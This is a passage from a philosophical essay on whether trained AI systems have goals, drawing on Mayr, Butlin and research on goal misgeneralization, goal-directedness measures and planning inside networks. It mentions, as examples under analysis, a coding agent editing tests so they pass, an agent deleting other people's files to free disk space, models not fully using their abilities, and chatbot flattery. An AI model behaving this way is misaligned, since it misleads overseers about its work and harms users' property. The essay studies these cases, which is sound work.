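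*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend in a much simpler test, where a direct instruction conflicts with a hint about what will score well. Later in training, the model followed the hint more often, even when the researchers wrote it in a deliberately unreadable programming language that the model had to decode first. A comment on the results says of the model's motive that "we can't tell what it is".

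### One update at several levels

Which category fits training depends on the level at which we describe it. In the third step of the small example, θ goes from 1.08 to 1.464. An electrical engineer could explain this step by the charges on a chip, where each tiny circuit settles at a voltage much as iron settles at a temperature. At that level the process is teleomatic. A programmer would explain the same step by the update rule, and at that level the process is teleonomic, on the reading of Mayr that admits artefacts. Later, θ stays near 3 because values near 3 keep the loss low, which resembles the adaptive explanation of a zebra's stripes.

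These explanations are compatible, as they are for a turtle's swim. Mistakes come from applying a conclusion about one level to another. The script is directed at a low loss, but that doesn't mean the network it produces is. *Optimisation* (2026) similarly warns against confusing two reasons why something may be very good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour for achieving it. The trash collector's habits could come entirely from selection.

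The closest match to natural selection may be the development of many models over time, rather than a single training run. Companies train many models, test them, abandon some and reuse the methods behind the successful ones. *The Selfish Machine* discusses Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in fitness and inheritance. This process involves a real population, and no script specifies what it should achieve as a whole. It may also preserve traits that no training reward favoured. If customers stay longer with chatbots that flatter them, for example, flattery could become common across the industry even if no developer rewarded it.

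## Which category fits a trained policy's behaviour

The coding agent's weights stop changing when training ends. If somebody then gives it a file it has never seen, the obvious category for its behaviour is teleonomic, because Mayr took the idea of a program from computers. In a passage that Junger reproduces, Mayr wrote that an individual can act purposefully if it has been "programmed", in the sense that computers are, and he counted a programmed computer as such an individual. He thought an animal acting on its genetic code was "no more nor less purposive" than a computer programmed to respond appropriately to its inputs.

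Mayr was thinking of computers that ran instructions written by people. Engineers wrote the software that runs the coding agent's network, but that software only multiplies, adds and passes on results. The same software could run weights that translate Finnish, so whatever makes this network edit tests must be in its weights or in the text it receives.

### Weights as a program

The coding agent's weights meet two of Mayr's requirements for a program. They exist before the agent opens the file, and they control what it does, because different weights would produce different edits from the same file and request.

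Mayr asked whether anyone could explain a computer by natural laws alone, without mentioning information or instructions. An engineer could in principle trace every voltage in the chip while the agent edits the test. But the same weights on another make of chip would produce much the same edit through different voltages. Tracing the voltages would not show what the two runs have in common, so the behaviour is not merely teleomatic.

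Mayr also required a blueprint of the goal, and it is harder to say whether weights contain one. A hypothetical cleaning robot works in a corridor of five squares, with its charger on square 5. Its whole policy is "on squares 1 to 4, move right; on square 5, stay". The robot reaches the charger from anywhere in the corridor and returns if somebody pushes it away. But the policy doesn't refer to a charger, and if the owner moves the charger to square 1, the robot still goes to square 5. A second robot stores the number of the charger's square and works out which way to go. Changing that number from 5 to 1 makes it go to square 1 from anywhere in the corridor.

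The second robot clearly has a program in Mayr's sense. The first has instructions but no blueprint of the goal, like a young starling that inherits only a heading. Training could produce either policy, since both reach the charger equally well as long as the charger doesn't move. Knowing that a network has weights is therefore not enough to tell whether they encode a goal, because the answer can differ from one network to another.

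With language models, the goal may also be written outside the weights. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023 with 25 characters. At each step, software collects a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, prompts a language model for the character's next action, and carries out that action in the town. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event.

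Here the blueprint is an English sentence in a text file, and the instructions for using it are in the weights. Mayr's definition doesn't require the two to be in the same place, so the file and the weights together can count as a program. A user's request to a coding agent may work the same way. But a written goal is a blueprint only if it controls the behaviour. An agent that edits a test when asked to fix the code may be following something other than the request.

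### Frozen weights and open programs

Frozen weights resemble one of Mayr's closed programs, since nothing the coding agent encounters during use changes them. The agent's behaviour can still depend on what it has learned since training. If a user mentions that the project's tests are in an unusual folder, the agent can go straight to that folder an hour later, because the message is still part of its input. Similarly, a gosling learns what its parent looks like without any change to its DNA.

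When the conversation ends, the agent loses this information unless its software saves it in a memory file for the next session. This file does the same job as the trace of home water in a salmon's nervous system, though anyone with access can read the file, change it or copy it into another agent.

Mayr called the gosling's program open because of what the whole bird can take in. The comparable thing here is the whole running system, including its stored text, so its program is open too. The network alone could be called closed, because its input is the whole conversation and the same conversation always produces the same probabilities. By contrast, an image classifier with frozen weights is closed even as a whole system, since it gives a picture the same label whatever pictures came before.

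This affects what a safety test can establish. A tester who always starts with an empty memory learns how the agent behaves before it has stored anything, but the agent might behave differently after a month of keeping notes.

### Butlin's two conditions for agency

Mayr's definition concerns what controls behaviour now, whereas Butlin asks how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. In this theory, behaviour is an action if it is caused by an internal state that correlates with something in the environment, and if the system learned to respond to that state partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets because some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and pecking in that state brings food.

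Butlin thinks Dretske's theory counts too many systems as having goals. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas presumably produce a characteristic pattern inside it, and training connected that pattern to the label "panda" because the two occurred together. AlexNet therefore seems to meet Dretske's conditions but, like a heart, it has a function without having a goal.

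AlexNet's answers also have no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning they usually would, so an output can be worth producing for what it makes possible later. Butlin calls this *instrumental value*, and on his view something is an agent if and only if

1. it responds differently to different inputs, at least some of the time, because of a process that involves learning, and
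2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs lead to later inputs influences it, and that it functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

His main example of an agent is DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. It used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the method corrects the estimate by some fraction of the error

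R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action available there. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a very simple coding system learns this way. It can guess at a repair, which makes the test pass one time in five and so earns 0.2 on average. Or it can read the error log, which earns nothing but reveals the fault, and then make a repair that always earns 1. The estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction removes half the error. The table shows the estimates after each attempt in which the system reads the log and then makes the repair.

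| Attempt | Estimated value of reading the log | Estimated value of the repair that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |

The first attempt raises only the value of the repair. The second attempt passes some of that value back to reading the log, which is already worth more than a guess. The estimated value of reading climbs towards 0.9, although reading never earns a reward directly. The system learns to read the log because of what reading leads to, and AlexNet's training could not have taught it to do that.

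Butlin holds that all agents, and only agents, have goals. Parts of a system can have functions, but only the whole system can have goals, because it is the whole system that interacts with an environment over an episode. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. He attributes goals even to systems that use Monte Carlo control, a method that averages the total reward that followed each action without recording which situation the action led to.

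A goal in this sense is therefore a kind of consequence etiology, applied to the behaviour of a whole system. It is closer to Mayr's adapted features than to his programs. On Butlin's account, the first cleaning robot has the goal of reaching the charger if it learned its policy by reinforcement learning, even though nothing in the policy encodes a charger.

A system can also meet Mayr's standard but fail Butlin's. A programmer could give a route planner a complete map and a destination, and have it search many moves ahead. The planner would have a blueprint of its goal and instructions for reaching it, so it would meet Mayr's definition about as well as any machine could. By Butlin's standard it would not be an agent, because it has learned nothing. Butlin also generally excludes systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best, since pulling one lever doesn't change the choice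 they face next.

### A copy with a different history

Engineers could record what the log-reading system does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The second network would also read the log before making a repair. Butlin holds that the original is an agent and the copy is not, although they behave identically.

His reason is that the copy's training only compared each of its answers with the recorded one and took no account of what happened next. Instrumental value explains the copy's behaviour only because such value helped to produce the training data. Butlin similarly accepts that a perfect replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because it has no history of learning.

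But a copy often inherits the status that the original's history gave it. A zebra foal's stripes have a function because of what stripes did for its ancestors, even if they have not yet protected the foal from flies. Companies run many copies of the same file of weights, and if one copy is an agent, presumably they all are. The supervised copy reads the log because the original did, and the original did so because reading it led to reward. It is unclear why this history should stop counting when it is passed on through recorded examples instead of a file.

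Butlin could answer that supervised learning reproduces habits whether or not they are useful. If the original had pointlessly opened the log twice, the copy would have learned to do that too. But inheritance and file copying also preserve pointless habits.

He has a better argument for considering history at all. Neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning at the moment it produces an output, so they would be hard to tell apart under a theory based only on that moment. This shows that history can explain a difference between two unlike systems, but not that two systems with the same inner workings could differ in whether they have goals.

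In practice, the copy's inner workings might well differ from the original's, because training on records fixes the copy's answers only for the situations in those records. If a log is missing one day, the original might look for it elsewhere while the copy tries to open a file that isn't there. This difference would matter to anyone relying on the copy, and a tester could discover it without knowing how either system learned. A system's history is useful evidence about how it will behave in new situations, but direct tests can outweigh it.

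Under Mayr's definition, the original and the copy belong in the same category if they contain the same program. Cases like this occur in practice, since developers train models on recorded answers from other models. A coding agent may have learned some habits that way and others from its own rewards. Butlin's view allows for such mixtures, because he thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning of the right kind comes to explain more of its outputs.

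### Language models and rewards over many steps

In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. When such a model writes, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so choosing words for what they make possible later might help. During training, however, the next word always comes from an existing text, whatever the model predicts, so the model has no chance to learn to use the effects of its outputs. *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly argues that a pure predictor has no apparent incentive to develop ways of influencing the world that extend beyond a single prediction.

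This conclusion applies to few of the models people now use, because developers usually follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o3. Suppose the coding agent's training lets it open files, run commands and read the results, and the reward comes when the tests run at the end. Every command affects what the agent sees next, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. Such training meets both of Butlin's conditions. The agent keeps its goal after its developers freeze the weights, since it still acts as it does because of that training.

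Saying that the agent has a goal in this sense means only that its habits developed because they contributed to reward. We still wouldn't know whether the agent represents reward, a passing test or working code, or which of these it would pursue if it had to choose between them.

Chatbots that learn from human ratings of their replies are a less clear case. According to Sorbonne Université, Butlin (2024) counts them as agents, though with a qualification. Reinforcement learning makes them sensitive to the instrumental value of each word, but training scores single replies, not whole conversations. A chatbot rewarded this way gains nothing by asking a question whose answer would improve its next reply, unless the raters like the question itself. It would gain by asking if the reward were for the whole conversation.

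This case reveals a gap in Butlin's 2022 conditions, which don't say what counts as a single output. A chatbot qualifies as an agent if each word is an output, because each word changes the next input. But if the output is a whole reply, producing it ends the episode, and the chatbot is no more an agent than the system choosing between slot machines. Butlin took a translation system's outputs to be whole sentences when he argued that it wasn't an agent. For the coding agent, the choice of unit makes no difference as long as each command counts as an output, because commands change files and so change what the agent reads next.

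The 2024 work also allows for learning that doesn't change the weights. A chatbot without this extra training is a borderline case of agency, depending on how systematically it can learn within a conversation. The characters in Smallville count as agents because their memories and periodic reflection let them learn which actions serve their goals. Reflexion, a design in which a language model evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones, clearly counts as an agent. So the features that make a program open in Mayr's sense can also help make a system an agent in Butlin's sense.

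### Whose goals they are

Some philosophers would say this misses the point because a machine's goals always belong to somebody else. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows because of something in its own nature. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, but nothing in the wood is directed at sleep. Fourie argues that an AI system's ends are likewise imposed from outside, by the people who design, train and deploy it.

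Fourie also explains how such a system could do things nobody asked for. Aristotle observed that if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, and he called this *hypothetical necessity*. Similarly, if a company gives an AI system a long task where resources are scarce, the task may require the system to acquire more of them. For example, a coding agent that keeps running out of disk space might delete somebody else's files. Fourie concludes that people should expect and manage such behaviour, because it can't be removed the way a bug can.

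But hypothetical necessity alone does not explain the deletion. A house needs bricks, but that need doesn't supply them. Something in the agent, either a habit from training or reasoning about the task, must connect the shortage of space with the command to delete. To find out which, a researcher would have to examine the policy as well as the end the company imposed.

Nahas starts from organisms and reaches a similar conclusion about artefacts. He thinks a thing has a function when it contributes to an agent's goal by taking part in a goal-directed activity. Artefact functions therefore depend on agents, which he takes to be systems that pursue a way of life through many activities that fit together over a life cycle. By that standard, a coding agent is probably just part of a programmer's activity, as a knife is part of a cook's.

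Other philosophers ground purpose in self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, point out that a living body uses energy to keep rebuilding the parts that keep it going. The heart's function is to pump blood because the other organs need this to maintain themselves, and the heart needs those organs in turn. This account relies on how the body is organised now, so it doesn't need a history of selection.

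Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from metabolism to behaviour. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. A single self-sustaining habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a network of interdependent habits can have its own standards, by which an action fails if it disrupts the network.

A trained policy fits this account poorly. After training, its weights stay the same however often the agent succeeds or fails, and they don't weaken with disuse. During reinforcement learning, the agent's habits do strengthen with use, but an external scoring rule determines which ones. An agent that writes its own notes fits somewhat better, because its notes affect what it does next, including what it writes.

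Yet the same philosophers list three requirements for goal-directed behaviour that a coding agent can at least appear to meet. The behaviour must begin in a way that ties it to a goal, adjust to disturbances or switch to another strategy, and end by recognising success or giving up for a sensible reason. The agent starts work when it finds a failing test, tries another repair if one fails, and stops when the test passes or it reports that it can't continue. An artefact may behave in these ways without maintaining itself, whereas animals do both.

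Those who emphasise the maker's ends are right about where those ends come from, but that doesn't settle what controls the behaviour now. If an officer fires a homing torpedo at an enemy ship and it turns back towards the officer's own ship, which has louder engines, its extrinsic purpose is still to sink the enemy. But to predict its next turn, the crew need to know that it follows the loudest engine. Fourie can accept this, since he says an artefact may malfunction by its maker's standards while still operating according to its actual structure. Mayr held that a program's origin is irrelevant to whether it counts as a program.

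The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a test for whether a maker controls each of a thing's movements. According to Sorbonne Université, they hold that something lacks mental states if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A puppeteer's thoughts about a marionette's movements explain those movements, so the marionette has no mental states. The coding agent passes this test, because its developers had no beliefs about this edit and may not know that the file exists. Passing rules out treating every edit as something the developers did, but it doesn't prove that the agent has a mind.

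In *Representation and Agency*, Shea explains agency by how a system works now. To be an agent, the system must represent goals and calculate how to achieve them, and it needs mechanisms that keep its representations consistent and its behaviour unified. He thinks engineers could provide such mechanisms by design or through training. On this view, a system that repaired a file and later undid the repair for no reason would be less of an agent, whoever had built it.

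Butlin's later work shows how a system could have goals without having desires. He grants that the Smallville characters represent their goals. But their designers fixed those goals, and the characters have no process for making them coherent, whereas people revise their desires when they find that two conflict. He therefore doubts that the characters want anything, although he accepts that they are agents.

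Self-maintenance theorists can still say that nothing goes wrong for the coding agent when it fails, whereas a turtle that can't find food starves. If they are right, this could affect whether anyone can harm the agent, but it wouldn't make the agent less likely to delete a user's files.

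## Which category fits a system's apparent goals

An observer who watches the coding agent may decide that it wants tests to pass. That apparent goal could be a pattern that helps the observer predict what the agent will do. It could be the effect that training favoured, which would make it the counterpart of one of Mayr's adapted features. It could also be a state that the agent represents and tries to bring about, as in Mayr's purposive behaviour. All three may be true of one agent, but one can also be true without the others. For example, training might have rewarded passing tests but produced an agent that represents only the approval of whoever checks its work as its goal.

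### Goals as patterns that predict behaviour

Someone playing chess against a computer expects it to save its queen, even without knowing anything about its code. The player predicts the computer's moves by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. He held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

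MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. A system scores highly for a goal if the assumption that it pursues that goal predicts its choices much better than guessing would:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ is a prediction of it based on the assumed goal. The sum runs over the system's choices, where d is the option it takes in situation s and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The measure uses a separate prediction for each level of success at the goal, so it can be applied to clumsy systems as well as perfect ones. Each prediction is the most random behaviour that would achieve that level ("entropy" is a measure of randomness), and the final score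 comes from the most accurate prediction.

In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or its right with equal probability, and moves one way. Getting the cheese has a value U of 1 and missing it a value of −1. For a single choice like this, each prediction has the form

π′(d | s) = e^(βU(d)) / (e^(βU(left)) + e^(βU(right)))

where β says how reliably the mouse picks the better side. If β is 0, the prediction is a coin toss. If β is 0.69, the two exponentials are 2 and 0.5, so the prediction is that the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. That is the best prediction for a mouse that really does so eight times in ten. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, while guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible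 score for one choice between two options.

The same formula gives scores for other mice and for another possible goal, being on the right-hand side.

| Mouse | Score for cheese | Score for being on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the cheese 8 times in 10 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always moves right | 0 | 0.69 |

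A mouse that flees cheese scores as highly as one that seeks it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither mouse's behavior looks accidental, and they note that a minus sign would distinguish the two.

Suppose the experimenter always puts the cheese on the right. The mouse that seeks cheese and the mouse that always moves right then behave identically, and each scores 0.69 for both goals. Their scores differ only when the experimenter moves the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a system's true goals may be the ones that still predict its behaviour when conditions change.

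The measure can also be used to search a class of possible goals for the one with the highest score, which may be a goal that nobody set. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a windy grid to a goal area beside a cliff. As MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The search over all goals still returned a high score. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its path better than the goal it was given.

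Any system without randomness gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the observer has to rule out such goals in advance by choosing which outcomes to consider. A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goals either, since the observer may have left out the relevant outcome. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as evidence about a system's goals, which seems right.

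*Formalising the intentional stance 1* gives a more general result about how many goals fit the same behaviour. It represents an observer's attribution to a system as a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary environment that also sends out a signal whenever the system succeeds. The environment represents the system's supposed beliefs about the world, and the signal represents what it supposedly wants. The system need not receive the signal. An attribution is permissible if the system's policy would give it the best chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

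Every system has at least one permissible attribution of beliefs and goals, though it may be trivial. For instance, if a system is assigned a goal it can never achieve, everything it does is optimal. For a system without randomness, there is always an attribution so specific that only the system's exact policy would be optimal, but many other attributions also fit. A mouse that always moves right may want to be on the right, or it may want cheese and wrongly believe that cheese is always on the right. A change in the attributed beliefs can offset a change in the attributed goals because behaviour reveals only their combined effect.

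A permissible goal attribution also doesn't reveal a system's mechanism. The paper treats goals and mechanisms as two ways to explain the same system, and leaves open what else a "true" agent might need. The two cleaning robots in the last section would have the same goal attributed to them as long as the charger stayed in place, even though one follows a fixed rule and the other uses a stored destination.

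Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments is that a goal can always be specified in more detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or only to secure it. Each added condition makes a different goal. On their view, a score like MEG describes how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system. The argument shows that behaviour never fixes a goal in every detail, but behaviour can still rule out some goals. Offering the mouse a different piece of cheese would settle whether it wanted that particular one.

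### How hard language models try

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

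GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of five blocks. Random choice gives 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If the model averages 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

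To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure them any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. In one test, the model only had to report the height of a single block. The researchers used its errors to simulate 10,000 attempts at the full task and estimate how well it would do if it measured equally carefully throughout. In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while the program sometimes changed their actions or interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

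Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. On the five-block version of one task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, and one of the readings was 11.32 cm, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built poor towers without doing so. No model was clearly making full use of its abilities on the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. The models ranked in much the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something stable about each model.

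Long conversations can make language models perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than on the undivided task, so length alone does not explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

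These models date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking. It measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would compete with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model isn't trying or that it is trying hard to do something else, and the difference would matter a great deal to a safety team.

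### When the pursued end is not the rewarded one

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known demonstration that an agent can pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

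An agent that runs right will collect some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent, included to measure how often this happens by accident, got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the training levels largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, reports that scattering the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

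In training, running right led to the coin, much as crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon usually leads newly hatched turtles to the sea. On the selected-effects theory, getting the coin is a good candidate for the function of running right, because reaching the wall without a coin there would have earned no reward.

Langosco and colleagues tried to show mathematically that this failure differs from incompetence. In a small grid, they calculated the probability that a policy's path came from something pursuing a goal rather than from a fixed routine with no goal. A policy that reliably went to where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. For a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. An observer could therefore correctly attribute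 a goal to the first policy and still be wrong to assume that it was the rewarded one.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder separation, this time between the end a language model pursued and the goal in its instructions. The model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, had to cross a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. It generally did well, though less so on large grids with many walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first.

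The researchers then removed the door but left the key, making it useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key.

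Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys usually mean progress in games, and that its instructions did not fully override this association. This is plausible, but CoinRun is a clearer case because its developers knew exactly what they had rewarded, whereas nobody has shown which part of GPT-OSS-20B's training produced its tendency to go for the key. The tendency was also weak, since the model left the useless key alone most of the time when the key wasn't on one of two equally good routes.

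### Tests for purposive behaviour

Mayr's purposive behaviour requires a mental representation of the goal, and Okasha gives two possible examples from research on birds. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads a predator away from its chicks, adjusting the display to the predator's position and movement. Scrub jays put off hiding food while other birds are watching, or hide it where they can't see. The researchers who studied these birds thought only beliefs and desires could explain such well-timed behaviour.

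The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two stricter criteria, which Okasha discusses. The *goal criterion* requires an action to be sensitive to whether its outcome is still a goal for the animal. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after an experimenter conditions it to dislike that food, the pressing is a habit. The *instrumental criterion* requires the action to be sensitive to what causes the reward. If the food starts to depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this change. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria.

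Both criteria are easy to adapt for a coding agent. To apply the goal criterion, a user could explain that one test should fail for now because it records a known fault that the team will fix later. An agent that makes it pass anyway is probably following a habit. To apply the instrumental criterion, somebody could restore the original tests before every run, so that editing them no longer works. An agent pursuing a passing test should notice this from the results and try to fix the code. The late copy of OpenAI's o3 discussed earlier seems to have met a version of this criterion, since it changed its behaviour once further training changed its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

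GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour around the key gives a mixed result on the goal criterion. Whether the model fetched the key depended largely on whether the key was useful, as expected if fetching it were only a means to opening the door. But the remaining tendency to fetch it when it wasn't useful looks like a habit. Okasha warns against expecting a clear result from any behavioural test, because the link between mental representations and observed behaviour is too indirect.

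He also thinks, like several earlier critics, that the instrumental criterion is too strict. An animal could act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn new facts about causes. This objection matters more for neural networks. The CoinRun agent's weights were fixed during testing and it had no memory, so it couldn't have learned anything from one level to the next. It would have failed the criterion even if it had represented the coin in perfect detail.

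The opposite error is to infer a representation from clever behaviour, as people did with the *Portia* spider until experiments showed that it follows a simple rule. Experimenters can test a neural network more thoroughly than a spider, because they can change one of the network's internal states and observe the effect.

### Plans and goals inside networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible, and planning ahead helps. In 2019 researchers introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban very well after ordinary reinforcement learning, although it has no built-in planning procedure.

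Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in one of these networks. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. The predictions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

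A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the agent's activations so that the squares on the short route carried the probe's pattern for "never" and the start of the long route carried the pattern for the correct direction. They counted the change as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made similar changes with patterns from untrained probes.

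| Layer of the network | Agent walks the long way | Same, untrained probe | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with untrained probes varied widely, but trained probes did better in every layer. The agent went on to solve the level by a worse route that the researchers had chosen for it, so its behavior wasn't merely disrupted.

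*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network makes its plans. The network's activations form a stack of grids, called *channels*, that match the game board. In many of these, the path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move off that square in a certain direction. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3 per cent. By editing the channels for box and agent movements, the researchers made the agent take a different action of their choice in 88.1 per cent of cases.

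The network builds its routes from both ends, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop. Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to improve the agent, which had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares. When they strengthened the connections that lengthen routes, it solved a 40 by 40 board.

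This is strong evidence that the network represents a plan and that the plan controls the agent's behavior. The evidence that it represents a goal is slightly less direct, because the interventions changed the agent's route or next move but left the targets where they were. Some channels mainly record where the targets are, and the backward part of each route starts from the targets, so they seem to serve as goals in the planning. A more direct test would be to make those channels record a target on an empty square and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

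Even without that test, the network meets Okasha's requirement of a represented goal better than a young starling on its first migration does. Whether the network is also purposive in Mayr's sense depends on what he meant by "mental". If he meant that the system must be conscious of its targets, these experiments give no evidence that the network qualifies.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, the best probe identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the goal on or near the right square. The model's moves suited the reconstructed map 82.5 per cent of the time. On average, 57.9 per cent of its mistakes would have been good moves if the reconstructed map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues infer that many mistakes came from an inaccurate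 representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these cases must be due to chance, though, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing its activations. Replacing them in a single layer had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the words that describe the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't identify a particular state as the goal. Arghal and colleagues say that causal links remain to be established.

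Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers will generally be able to find a system's goals by looking inside it. Two systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But the networks only sorted data points into two groups, and on Butlin's account a system that learns only to sort has no goals. The result is a reason for caution about reading goals from raw weights, but it doesn't count against the Sokoban experiments, which studied a network's activations while it was pursuing something.

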